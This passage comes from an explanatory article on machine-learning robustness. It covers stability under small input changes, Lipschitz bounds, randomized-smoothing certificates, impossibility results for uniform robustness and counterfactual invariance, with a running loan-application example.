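# Robustness of machine-learning models: stability under small input changes and invariance to irrelevant attributes

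## What it means for a model's output to be stable

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output using a rule learned from examples. Engineers call the model robust when its output stays the same, or nearly the same, under changes to the input that should not matter. Perturbation robustness is stability under small alterations, such as noise in a photograph or a typing error in a sentence. Attribute invariance is stability under changes in something irrelevant to the task, such as the first name of a loan applicant. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be robust. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act sets no metrics or acceptance thresholds for robustness, so much depends on how one defines the word.

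A bank's model recommends approving a loan to Daniel, a bus driver who reports a yearly income of 48,000 dollars. Suppose three edits are made to his application, one at a time. His income becomes 48,001 dollars, his job title becomes "bus drivr", and his first name becomes Danielle. Most people would expect the same recommendation after each edit, though for different reasons. A dollar is too little to affect anyone's ability to repay, and the typo doesn't change his job. The name change could be large by some measures, since it may signal a different sex, but it has nothing to do with repayment.

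### One condition on pairs of inputs

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe a model as a function f that assigns a label to each input, for instance "spam" or "not spam" to an email. In the loan case the input x is the completed form and the output f(x) is the bank's recommendation. Most classifiers reach such a recommendation in two steps. They compute a score, which varies continuously, and then convert it into a decision, which jumps. Suppose the bank's model estimates the probability of repayment and approves everyone at 0.60 or above, and suppose Daniel scores 0.64. An edit that lowers his score to 0.61 has moved the score and left the decision alone. For an applicant at 0.601, a drop of 0.002 is enough to turn approval into refusal. Two people can therefore test the same model with the same edits and disagree about its stability because one of them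 looked at scores and the other at decisions. (Grote and colleagues also separate the model's prediction from what a human does with it. A loan officer may overrule the model; "decision" below means the model's own categorical output.)

Every notion of robustness in the loan example fits one general form:

for every pair (x, x′) in a relation R, d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ.

R is the set of input pairs that ought to receive similar outputs, d is a distance between outputs, and δ is the tolerance. For scores, d can be the plain difference. For decisions, d is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ, and the tolerance is zero. Nearly all the variety lies in R:

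- A distance ball. R contains all pairs whose inputs lie within some distance ε of each other, for example all pairs of applications that differ by at most one dollar of income.
- A list of meaning-preserving edits. R pairs each input with its misspelled, reformatted or paraphrased versions.
- A swap of one attribute. R contains pairs that agree in every field except one, such as the first name.

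*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to bring together problems that had been studied under separate names, including individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar outcomes, and the robustness of image classifiers to pixel changes. It also shows how to express similarity in meaning as a distance, by running both inputs through a second model that places texts or images with similar content near each other and measuring how far apart they land. The test is then only as good as the second model. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) goes further in merging the cases and encodes robustness as fairness with an empty set of sensitive attributes.

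The three relations overlap. A common distance for text, the Levenshtein distance, counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Driver" is one edit from the typo "drivr" and also one edit from "diver", a different occupation. Changing Daniel to Danielle takes two edits, so a ball of radius two around Daniel's form contains that name swap, while a swap from Daniel to Margaret lies far outside it. Distance alone therefore does not distinguish a typo from a change of occupation, and it does not depend on which attributes matter.

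A stability condition must also specify which pairs of inputs it covers. Local robustness covers only pairs that contain one given input, such as Daniel's form, and gives no guarantee for anyone else. This gap motivates the global definitions in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), which cover the whole input space. A third option, used by Gupta and colleagues, is to apply the condition to decisions a model has actually made. Their monitor stores past inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have received dissimilar outputs. It raised a considerable number of alarms even for models that had received state-of-the-art robustness training.

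Boetius and Leue (2023) show in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that requiring global robustness of decisions can force a model to ignore an input. If any two applications that differ only in income, and by at most one dollar, must get the same decision, then an income of 48,000 dollars must get the same decision as 47,999, which must get the same as 47,998, and so on down to zero, so the model has to ignore income. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a geometric version of this point, in which two regions with different decisions need a strip between them where either decision is acceptable. The usual solutions are to apply the tolerance to the score rather than the decision, to let the model output "not robust here" near the boundary, or to apply the condition only where the model is confident.

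The name swap does not have this problem, because repeated swaps only produce copies of Daniel's form with other names, never the form of somebody with half his income. A model can give exactly the same output for all forms that differ only in name and still tell good risks from bad, so zero tolerance is reasonable for attribute invariance but not for closeness.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

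The general form leaves open what f(x) stands for and how one chooses R. An analysis that Freiesleben and Grote published in 2023 supplies a checklist. As Grote and colleagues summarise it, robustness is a relation with several places: a target is robust to a modifier if the target stays relatively stable under changes to the modifier. Two limits complete the statement. The domain fixes which changes to the modifier count, and the tolerance fixes how far the target may move. A claim that leaves any of the four blank is unfinished. Here is how the bank might fill them in for its three edits:

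| Edit | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 to 48,001 dollars | Score | Income field | Changes of up to one dollar | 0.001 |
| "driver" to "drivr" | Decision | Job-title field | One-letter misspellings that leave the job recognisable | None |
| Daniel to Danielle | Score | First-name field | Any name on a fixed list of men's and women's names | None |

Each of these entries is a choice that mathematics doesn't settle. If the bank had picked the decision as the target in all three rows, it would have missed a model that lowers every Danielle's score by 0.03 without pushing this one below the cutoff. Tolerance depends on the stakes. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) repeat Freiesleben and Grote's example that a model supporting clinical decisions should have a much tighter tolerance than a spam filter.

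Tamponi and colleagues compress the four slots into two questions, robustness of what and robustness to what, and use them to examine existing standards. The European standard on neural networks describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". This sets no limit on the domain, and no model that makes real use of its input could literally meet it. Tamponi and colleagues also compare two published studies of disease detection from medical images. One group tested a kidney-cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other took a tuberculosis classifier trained on Chinese X-rays and tested it on American ones. Both groups used the same accuracy-like measure to compare performance before and after the change, and both called the result robustness. But a hospital could infer very little about performance on one test from a good result on the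 other.

### A limit on the rate of change

A fixed tolerance treats a change of one cent and a change of one dollar alike. A Lipschitz bound, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, ties the permitted output change to the size of the input change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for all x and x′,

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′).

Suppose that, with everything else on the form held fixed, the bank's score has L = 0.00001 per dollar of income. Then a change of a thousand dollars can move Daniel's score by at most 0.01. His score is 0.04 above the cutoff, and 0.04 divided by 0.00001 is 4,000, so no change in income of up to 4,000 dollars can reverse his approval. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) build their tutorial, *Lipschitz Thinking*, on dividing a margin by L in this way. They caution that a decision jumps at the boundary, so no classifier that gives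 more than one decision is Lipschitz in the strict sense, and that the phrase "Lipschitz classifier" refers to the underlying score.

A Lipschitz bound is stronger than a fixed tolerance. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) show in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that a Lipschitz constant L guarantees an output change of at most εL for inputs within ε, but that meeting a fixed tolerance does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant. For example, a score that jumps by 0.0005 whenever income passes a round thousand satisfies a tolerance of 0.001 for one-dollar changes. It has no Lipschitz constant on a continuous income scale, because two incomes on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close. Casadio and colleagues also trained small image networks with a penalty for breaking the Lipschitz condition. A verifier proved the fixed-tolerance condition for 100 percent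 of test images of clothing and 97 percent of traffic signs, compared with 0.5 and 0 percent for ordinary networks, but could not prove the Lipschitz condition for any image.

The Lipschitz constant must be adapted for text, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines its counterpart as the largest shift in the model's output distribution that a single Levenshtein edit can produce. For each input, the paper takes the largest shift caused by any edit within a set distance and divides it by the maximum possible shift. The robustness score is 1 minus this fraction, averaged over inputs. A value near 1 means high robustness on average, but the results of a few applicants could still depend on a single letter.

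### The input as it would have been

The name swap, apparently the simplest of the three relations, changes one field and holds the others fixed. Boetius and Leue, who formalise it, call it overly simplistic as a fairness criterion. A bank can satisfy it by deleting the first name from the data, but the model may still infer the applicant's sex from other fields, such as the job title or a gap in employment, and the swap test would not detect this.

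Causal notation can express the stricter idea. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write Z for the attribute that should not influence the prediction and X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had been z, with everything else fixed except what Z causes. If Z is the name on the form, then X(Danielle) is Daniel's form with a different name. If Z is the applicant's sex, X(female) is the form Daniel would have submitted had he been a woman, which might also list another job or a lower salary. Two inputs such as X(male) and X(female) form a counterfactual pair, meant to differ only in the attribute and what it causes. Changing only the name on the form therefore produces the counterfactual when Z is the name, but may produce a quite different form from the counterfactual when Z is the applicant's sex.

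A causal graph records such assumptions with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph for the loan needs only three nodes: the attribute Z, the application X, and the label Y, which is whether the borrower repays.

Z → X → Y

The arrow from Z to X means that the applicant's sex affects what appears on the form. The arrow from X to Y means that circumstances on the form, such as income, help cause repayment. The arrows can point in other directions in other tasks. In one example from Veitch and colleagues, a reviewer's opinion of a film (Y) and the film's genre (Z) both affect the text of the review (X), which gives Y → X ← Z.

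Z and Y can also be associated when neither causes the other. Veitch and colleagues list two ways this can happen, a common cause and selection into the data. If the bank's past officers had approved only those women who looked especially likely to repay, and the bank had kept repayment records only for approved loans, women in those records would repay more often than men. A model trained on the records could learn to use the first name, or anything that stands in for it, and its score for Daniel would then change when he became Danielle.

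Counterfactual invariance is a case of the general form in which the relation is counterfactual pairs and the tolerance is zero: f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. Nobody observes both halves of such a pair, since Daniel applies only once, as Daniel. A tester has to construct the missing half or look for statistical patterns that must appear in ordinary data if the condition holds. Veitch and colleagues derive these patterns from the graph.

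### Stable, accurate, and accurate somewhere else

A model that approves every applicant is perfectly stable but useless. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, and so is its flip rate, the share of input pairs on which the decision differs. Its accuracy can still be high, reaching 80 percent if 80 percent of applicants repay. Brau and colleagues show that formal guarantees of stability don't ensure correctness either, since a model that is confidently wrong about an input can be proven to stay wrong on all nearby inputs.

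They therefore use a combined measure, robust accuracy, which is the probability that a decision is both correct and stable within a given distance. If a model gets 850 of 1,000 applications right and is stable on 900, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 75 to 85 percent, depending on how the errors and instabilities overlap. The combined figure is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a model's failures come from errors or instability. Casadio and colleagues object to combining correctness and stability in a similar way during training. If the penalty compares the output for the altered input with the true label, it penalizes a model that is stable but wrong, and the engineer loses control of the balance between accuracy and stability. Comparing that output with the model's output for the original input avoids this.

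Stability and accuracy were closely related in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), in which Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues tested nine language models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question had 24 variants, which included paraphrases, stray characters and different sampling settings. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed, whether or not they were right. Accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in consistency. On an easy task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy ranged from 95 to 97 percent and consistency from 81 to 94 percent.

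The correlation between accuracy and consistency is partly arithmetic, because a model that answers a question correctly all 24 times has also answered it consistently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues counter this with a baseline that treats every answer as an independent draw. At 96 percent accuracy, the baseline gives about a 38 percent chance of 24 correct answers in a row, far below what the models achieved. But it assumes all questions are equally hard. A model that always gave the same wrong answers to the same 4 percent of questions and got the rest right would have 96 percent accuracy and perfect consistency, so the excess mostly shows that errors cluster on particular questions. The correlation also has large exceptions. On a reading-comprehension task, two models from the same family differed by one point in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78 percent of questions and the other on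 56 percent. The study did not cover closed models or deliberate attacks.

Many authors treat predictive performance as the thing that must stay stable. Ben Braiek and Khomh call a model robust if changes in the data do not push its performance below a permitted level, and *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) gives much the same definition. One measure that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe divides accuracy on altered data by accuracy on clean data. This ratio can miss instability altogether. If typos in 1,000 applications turn 50 correct decisions into errors and 50 errors into correct decisions, the ratio is exactly 1, even though the typos reversed the outcome for 100 applicants. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue more broadly that accuracy-based measures of robustness lack a theoretical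 justification, and propose a measure that needs no labels.

Performance definitions also cover distribution shift, where a model is used on a population unlike the one it was trained on. Suppose the bank trained its model on salaried employees and now begins to lend to freelancers. There is no pair (x, x′) to compare, because nobody has edited a form. The model may pass every test with dollars, typos and names and still be badly wrong about freelancers, because a given income predicts repayment differently for them. From here on, robustness means stability under a stated set of input changes, which is a separate property from accuracy on a new population.

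### Outputs that ought to move

If Daniel's income halves to 24,000 dollars, his chance of repaying presumably drops, and a sensible score should drop with it. The Lipschitz bound above permits a fall of up to 0.24 but does not require any fall. A model that still scores him at 0.64 shows excessive invariance, meaning that its output stays the same although the true label, the correct answer for the input, has changed. No stability test can catch this, because an unchanged output always passes. Catching it requires a different kind of condition, such as one that requires the score to fall by at least a stated amount when income halves. Monotonicity is a weaker condition, which Boetius and Leue also express as a relation on pairs. It requires that raising one input, such as income, never moves the output in the wrong direction.

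A small change in the input can also change the correct output. If the bank requires borrowers to earn at least 48,000 dollars, a model should give different outputs for incomes of 48,000 and 47,999. Casadio and colleagues mention images so ambiguous that a slight alteration ideally should change the class. Even changing only the borrower's gender can require a different output, for example in a scheme that lends only to women.

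A computer can check whether the output changes between Daniel and Danielle by running the model twice. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge, based on the task, whether it should have changed. Whether the original recommendation was right is a separate question. The bank finds out when Daniel has repaid the loan or failed to, but it usually never finds out for an applicant it refused.

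## What can be proved about small input changes

Running a model on two inputs shows whether its outputs differ, but there are usually far too many nearby inputs to test them all. A search that finds no harmful change may have missed one. Many defences for image classifiers seemed sound because known attacks failed, until stronger attacks broke them. A certificate is instead a proof that a particular model gives the same output for every input in a stated set around the original. The set is usually a ball, meaning every input within some distance of the original, and that distance is the certified radius.

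Exact certification methods either prove stability or establish that a harmful change exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had yet scaled beyond networks of moderate size. Conservative methods scale further because they can return no verdict when they fail to prove stability. This sometimes happens for inputs on which the model is stable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of instability.

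### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analyse, builds a new "smoothed" classifier on top of the original network and certifies the new classifier instead. It does not use any information about the network's internals. Suppose a network sorts photographs of road signs into "stop" and "other", with pixel values from 0 to 1.

1. The computer makes a noisy copy of the photograph. To every pixel it adds a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5.
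2. It makes many such copies and runs the network on each. The class that wins the most votes is the smoothed classifier's output.
3. It bounds the probability p that the network answers "stop" on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the leading class and then 100,000 fresh ones to compute a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of error. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies come out as "stop", the lower bound is about 0.9.
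4. It converts the bound into a radius, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The radius is therefore 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The last step works because a small shift of the photograph barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Suppose an attacker shifts the photograph by a distance d, and all we know about the network is that it classifies at least 90 percent of the old cloud as "stop". Cohen and colleagues prove that, of all such networks, the one that gives the smallest share of "stop" votes on the new cloud has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the shift. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the old centre, and the shift brings the centre d/0.5 standard deviations closer to it. In this worst case, the share of "stop" votes falls to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), which stays above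 one half as long as d is less than 0.64. This is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because for any longer shift some network with the same shares would change its smoothed output.

With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's probability. It equals σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

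The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be as fragile as before. Certification is also slow. One photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds to certify on the hardware of the time, although classifying one with 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Larger radii require more noise or vastly more copies, and noise destroys the detail that the network needs to tell one class from another.

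### Bounds that pass through the network

The main alternative is to follow the ball of possible inputs through the network, computing at each layer a region guaranteed to contain every value the layer could produce. If the final region lies wholly on one side of the decision boundary, the certificate holds with certainty, since nothing is sampled. But the regions grow too large. For example, suppose a network copies an input x into two units and then subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if x can be anything from 1 to 2, a method that tracks each unit separately can only bound the result between −1 and 1, because it ignores that the two units are always equal. Such overestimates accumulate over many layers until the bound is useless.

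Lipschitz bounds can also be too loose. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if no real input produces so large a change. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing distances, and from other operations that never increase a distance. Each layer then has a constant of 1, so their product is also 1. Dividing the margin by 1 leaves it unchanged, so with two classes the certified radius is the score's distance from the cutoff.

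The table compares their ImageNet results with the 2019 results for smoothing. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate at the given radius.

| Method | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
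| Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, the 2026 network improved on the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison (14.2 percent), but it still certified fewer images than smoothing had seven years before. However, its guarantee has no sampling error and doesn't require 100,000 runs per image. The largest version has about two billion parameters, and certified accuracy was still rising with size. On smaller datasets, size alone didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, quadrupling the parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 percent but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius tested, 0.42, from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting and countered it with synthetic training images.

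These radii are small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so a change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each value by less than one of the 255 brightness levels. Brightening the whole picture by ten levels is a change of length 15, far larger than any radius in the table. A certificate also does not show that the output ought to stay the same throughout the ball, and human labellers have disagreed with a certified model about images inside its radius.

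Both approaches divide a margin by a rate of change, but smoothing gets the rate from the noise without having to compute it from the network. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. In the road-sign example, dividing the margin of 1.28 by 1/0.5 gives 0.64 again.

### From pixels to people

The same reasoning applies beyond images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form that requires neither Gaussian noise nor continuous data. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) apply the method to individual fairness. They measure how far apart two people are by a weighted distance, where each feature's weight reflects how much a difference in that feature should count. They then add noise to every feature and output the vote shares rather than the winning class. They prove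 that, for a yes-or-no model, any two people's vote shares differ by at most the distance between them if the noise on a feature with weight w has variance 1/(2πw).

A loan example shows how much noise this can take. Suppose the bank decides that a difference of 10,000 dollars in income may move the share of approval votes by at most 0.1. The weight on income is then 10⁻¹⁰ per squared dollar, and the noise needs a standard deviation of about 39,900 dollars, nearly the whole income of a bus driver on 48,000. As the weight of a feature approaches zero, the noise grows without limit and drowns the feature out, which is how the method would treat an attribute such as sex. (Other features could still reveal it.)

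Smoothing reduced accuracy only modestly in Yeom and Fredrikson's experiments on four datasets, which covered income, reoffending, involvement in shootings and epileptic seizures. Networks smoothed with Gaussian noise roughly matched or beat logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. On the seizure data, the unsmoothed network was 96.6 percent accurate, compared with 82.2 percent for logistic regression, and smoothing lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points under two of the three distance measures. The theorem holds for any feature weights, fair or not, and these experiments took theirs from logistic regressions on the same data. A feature therefore counted for more if it helped to predict the outcome, whether or not anyone would have judged it a fair basis for treating people differently.

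Unlike verification, smoothing changes the model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that verification alone can prove an existing model fair but can't make an unfair one fairer, and argues for building the guarantee into training.

### A guarantee about the typical prompt

Both approaches are mostly impractical for large language models. According to *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), methods that bound a network's internal values need access to its weights and do not scale to such models, while smoothing would certify only a smoothed version of the model, which takes orders of magnitude more computation to run. In the paper's later version, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues therefore ask how often a model responds without bias rather than trying to prove that it always does.

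The method starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the words for a demographic group, for example a request to finish a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. A program draws a random string of tokens and puts it in front of every prompt. The language model answers each one, and an automatic bias detector compares the answers. After 50 random strings, a standard formula for proportions converts the number of unbiased results into a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

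If all 50 results are unbiased, the interval runs from 0.93 to 1. Raising the lower end to 0.99 would take nearly 370 results, all unbiased. For 250 sentences about professions, the average interval was close to this best case for all nine models, including the now outdated GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results varied more on 48 stereotypes about Black and white people. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, had an average interval from 0.71 to 0.92.

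Such an interval is a much weaker guarantee than a smoothing certificate, although both rest on random samples. Smoothing uses a probability to prove a result about every change within the radius, apart from the small chance of a sampling error, whereas the interval only estimates how often the model responds without bias to random strings. A model that responds without bias to 99.9 percent of those strings may respond with bias every time to one of the remainder, and an attacker would look for that one. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their guarantee as one about average behaviour. It also holds only for the distribution of strings that the tester chose.

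The interval doesn't account for mistakes by the detector either. On the sentences about professions, the detector agreed with human judgement in 76 percent of cases, so the true rate of bias could lie well outside the bounds. Refusals count as unbiased, so a model could earn an excellent certificate by refusing every prompt. The method also assumes that the group should make no difference to the answer. Chaudhary and colleagues exclude prompts where it might, such as a question about how to prepare for becoming a parent. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) add in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that an open-ended answer has no label or score to compare, so this kind of check depends entirely on the detector.

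*Lumos* (2025) specifies similar certificates for other properties, such as whether a model reveals private information from emails. *COFT* (2026) extends the approach to single tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. It bounds the gap between the model's next-token distribution and a counterfactual version of it, after discarding tokens to which either distribution gives a probability below some threshold. Because the threshold is in the bound's denominator, a bound with a threshold of 0.01 is informative only if the two distributions were already almost identical. Small gaps at each token could also add up over a long answer.

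### One radius for everyone

A smoothing certificate for a decision covers one input and has its own radius, which may be tiny. A bank might want a stronger guarantee, with one fixed radius within which no applicant's decision changes. Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that this guarantee is impossible unless the decision is trivial.

Suppose a line of applicants runs from a clear refusal to a clear approval. The first earns 12,000 dollars and is deep in debt, and the last earns 90,000 dollars and owes nothing. Each person in between earns 500 dollars more than the one before and owes slightly less, and neighbouring applications are closer together than the fixed radius. The model refuses the first applicant. Since no change within the radius may turn a refusal into an approval, it must also refuse the second, and so on until, after 156 steps, it refuses the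 applicant who earns 90,000 dollars and has no debts. If it approves that applicant instead, then somewhere in the line it refuses one person and approves the next, which violates the requirement.

Hornischer generalises Boetius and Leue's argument about one-dollar changes in income. He shows that its conclusion holds for any behaviour of any model, and for any notion of similarity that links all inputs by a chain of small steps. He compares the argument to one by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. The person warms up so gradually that, if they were always in a position to know when they felt cold, they would still have to feel cold at noon.

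The theorem doesn't apply where no chain connects the clear refusals to the clear approvals. If a gap wider than the radius separated the two groups, a model could refuse everyone in one and approve everyone in the other. Loan applicants aren't separated by such a gap. The theorem also doesn't apply to name swaps, because they never link applications with different incomes.

One might hope to escape by denying that realistic inputs form a chain. Hornischer's main theorem removes that assumption, along with any particular definition of similarity. It starts from four principles, which for loan approvals amount to the following:

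- If the model robustly approves an application, it approves it.
- If approval is a trustworthy behaviour, every approval is robust.
- If the model does not show some trustworthy behaviour on every application, there is at least one on which it robustly doesn't show it.
- If approval is trustworthy, so is the behaviour "approves, or robustly does not approve". In other words, one can also trust that a slight change won't trick the model into an approval.

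Each principle looks reasonable, but together they rule out borderline cases. Suppose the model refuses one application and approves a very similar one. The refused application then lacks the behaviour in the fourth principle. By the third principle, some application must robustly lack that behaviour. This means that the model refuses this application and every application similar to it, yet each of them has a similar application that the model approves. Since the application is similar to itself, it too must have a similar application that the model approves, which contradicts the model refusing every application similar to it. The proof adapts a result by the logician Frederic Fitch about whether all truths can be known.

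### Shrinking radii, shares and scores

The most obvious reply is to let the radius depend on the input. With the bank's cutoff of 0.60 and its limit of 0.00001 per dollar of income, an applicant who scores 0.599 is still refused after any change in income of less than 100 dollars. The radius falls to 10 dollars at a score of 0.5999 and to 10 cents at 0.599999. Every refusal has some radius, but the radii shrink toward the cutoff, so a chain of changes that each stay within the radius never reaches an approval. Hornischer thinks this notion is too weak, and he seems to be right. A typical network computes a continuous score, so all its refusals would count as robust, however poor its training. Requiring a minimum radius brings back the original problem.

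Smoothing certificates improve on this because they include the radius. The bank can see that a decision holds only for changes of up to 10 cents and send the application to a loan officer. If the model may abstain, the bank could even insist on a minimum radius, but it would have to allow a small change to turn a refusal into an abstention, though never into an approval. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues similarly abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can sometimes force it to abstain, but the chance that it returns the wrong class stays small.

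Hornischer finds a probabilistic notion more promising. An application counts as robustly refused if the model refuses most similar applications, say more than 70 percent, with closer ones counting for more. Suppose the model refuses everyone who earns under 48,000 dollars, and similar incomes follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars. Refusals are then robust up to an income of about 47,476 dollars, and not robust in the remaining 524 dollars or so below the threshold. Lowering the required share to one half removes this gap, but then barely more than half of the similar applications need to get the same decision. The notion also counts an approved application as robustly refused if nearly all similar ones are refused, and a decision can count as robust despite harmful changes if they are rare enough. Hornischer proves that the probabilistic version, too,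 leads to triviality if one keeps the last three principles and a weakened form of the first. Avoiding triviality requires giving up one of these, and his own example gives up the third.

A third reply is to apply the requirement to the score and drop it for the decision. Hornischer leaves a quantitative version of his framework as an open question, but a score with a Lipschitz bound can already satisfy a uniform requirement and still be useful. Counting income alone, the score may rise by 0.005 at each 500-dollar step along the line of applicants. Over 156 steps it can rise by 0.78, from 0.10 to 0.88. The chain argument forces every applicant in the line to get the same decision, but it doesn't force them to get the same score, because the small permitted differences add up. This is also why Yeom and Fredrikson can offer one guarantee for all pairs of people without making their model useless.

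The guarantee no longer holds once the bank turns the score into a yes or no. Yeom and Fredrikson point out that picking the class with the larger share is incompatible with the individual fairness they prove, because the decision jumps at the cutoff. The bank could keep the guarantee by approving each applicant with a probability equal to the score, but then two people with identical applications might get different answers. If the outcome can vary by degrees, as a loan's size or interest rate can, the bank can vary it smoothly with the score instead of using a cutoff.

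## What can be proved about invariance to an irrelevant attribute

A computer can generate the slightly altered photographs that a certificate covers, but not the loan application that Daniel would have submitted if he had been a woman. Researchers therefore assume that a model is invariant and derive the patterns that must then appear in ordinary data.

Most of this work follows Veitch and colleagues in defining counterfactual invariance as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the attribute Z. The equation must hold for each individual, apart from exceptions with probability zero. If Z is sex, for example, it isn't enough for men and women to get the same outputs on average.

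### Dividing a review by cause and effect

Suppose a shop wants to predict from the text of a product review whether customers will vote it helpful. The label Y is the vote, and the attribute Z is whether the review is positive or negative. The shop finds that changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. A causal graph with a node for every relevant feature of a text, such as its topic, tone and writing quality, would be hopelessly large. Veitch and colleagues instead divide the text into three parts, without having to specify which words belong to which:

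- The unaffected part doesn't depend on Z. It might include the topic, if the reviewer's sentiment has no influence on it.
- Another part has no influence on Y, though Z may influence it. It might include the choice between "great" and "bad", if readers ignore the verdict when they vote.
- The overlap depends on Z and also influences Y. An enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful.

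When the label influences the text, as with film reviews, the overlap is the part of the text that the critic's opinion (Y) and the film's genre (Z) both influence. A model that predicts the opinion may change its output when someone replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor.

Veitch and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the part of the input that the attribute doesn't affect. This restriction can make its predictions less accurate. The shop's model, for example, must ignore any length and detail that come from enthusiasm, even though they make a review more helpful.

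### Confounding and selection

Models often learn to use words that have no influence on the label Y, because those words indicate the irrelevant attribute Z, and Z predicts Y in the training data. This association between Z and Y can come from confounding or selection.

Confounding means that Y and Z share an unobserved common cause. If books tend to get more positive reviews than clothes, and book buyers are also more likely to vote a review helpful, then positive reviews will have more helpful votes even if sentiment doesn't affect how anyone votes.

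Selection means that an example enters the data only if it meets a condition that depends on both Y and Z. Suppose the data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. The horror films in the data will be better on average than the romantic comedies, even if the two genres are equally good overall.

### Patterns that an invariant model must show

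An invariant model uses only the part of the text that Z does not affect, so its predictions can be associated with Z only if that part is associated with Z. The causal graph shows when the two are associated. Two variables are generally associated if a path connects them, unless the path is blocked because two of its arrows meet at a common effect. Holding the common effect fixed, or selecting the data by it, unblocks the path. Holding any other variable on the path fixed blocks it.

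In the shop's case, with confounding, the path is

topic → votes ← type of buyer → sentiment.

Two arrows meet at the votes, so the path is blocked. The topic gives no information about the sentiment, and neither does a prediction based on the topic. An invariant model must therefore predict "helpful" equally often for positive and negative reviews. In symbols, f(X) ⊥ Z, where ⊥ means "is independent of".

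For film reviews the path is

genre ↔ opinion → unaffected part of the text,

where the double arrow stands for confounding or selection. No arrows meet at the opinion, so the path is open. If the comedies in the data are better than the horror films, an enthusiastic review is more likely to be about a comedy. Holding the opinion fixed blocks the path. Among critics who liked the film, an invariant model must predict "good" equally often for both genres, and the same must be true among critics who didn't. In symbols, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

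If selection rather than confounding links votes and sentiment in the shop's data, the path is

topic → votes → inclusion in the data ← sentiment.

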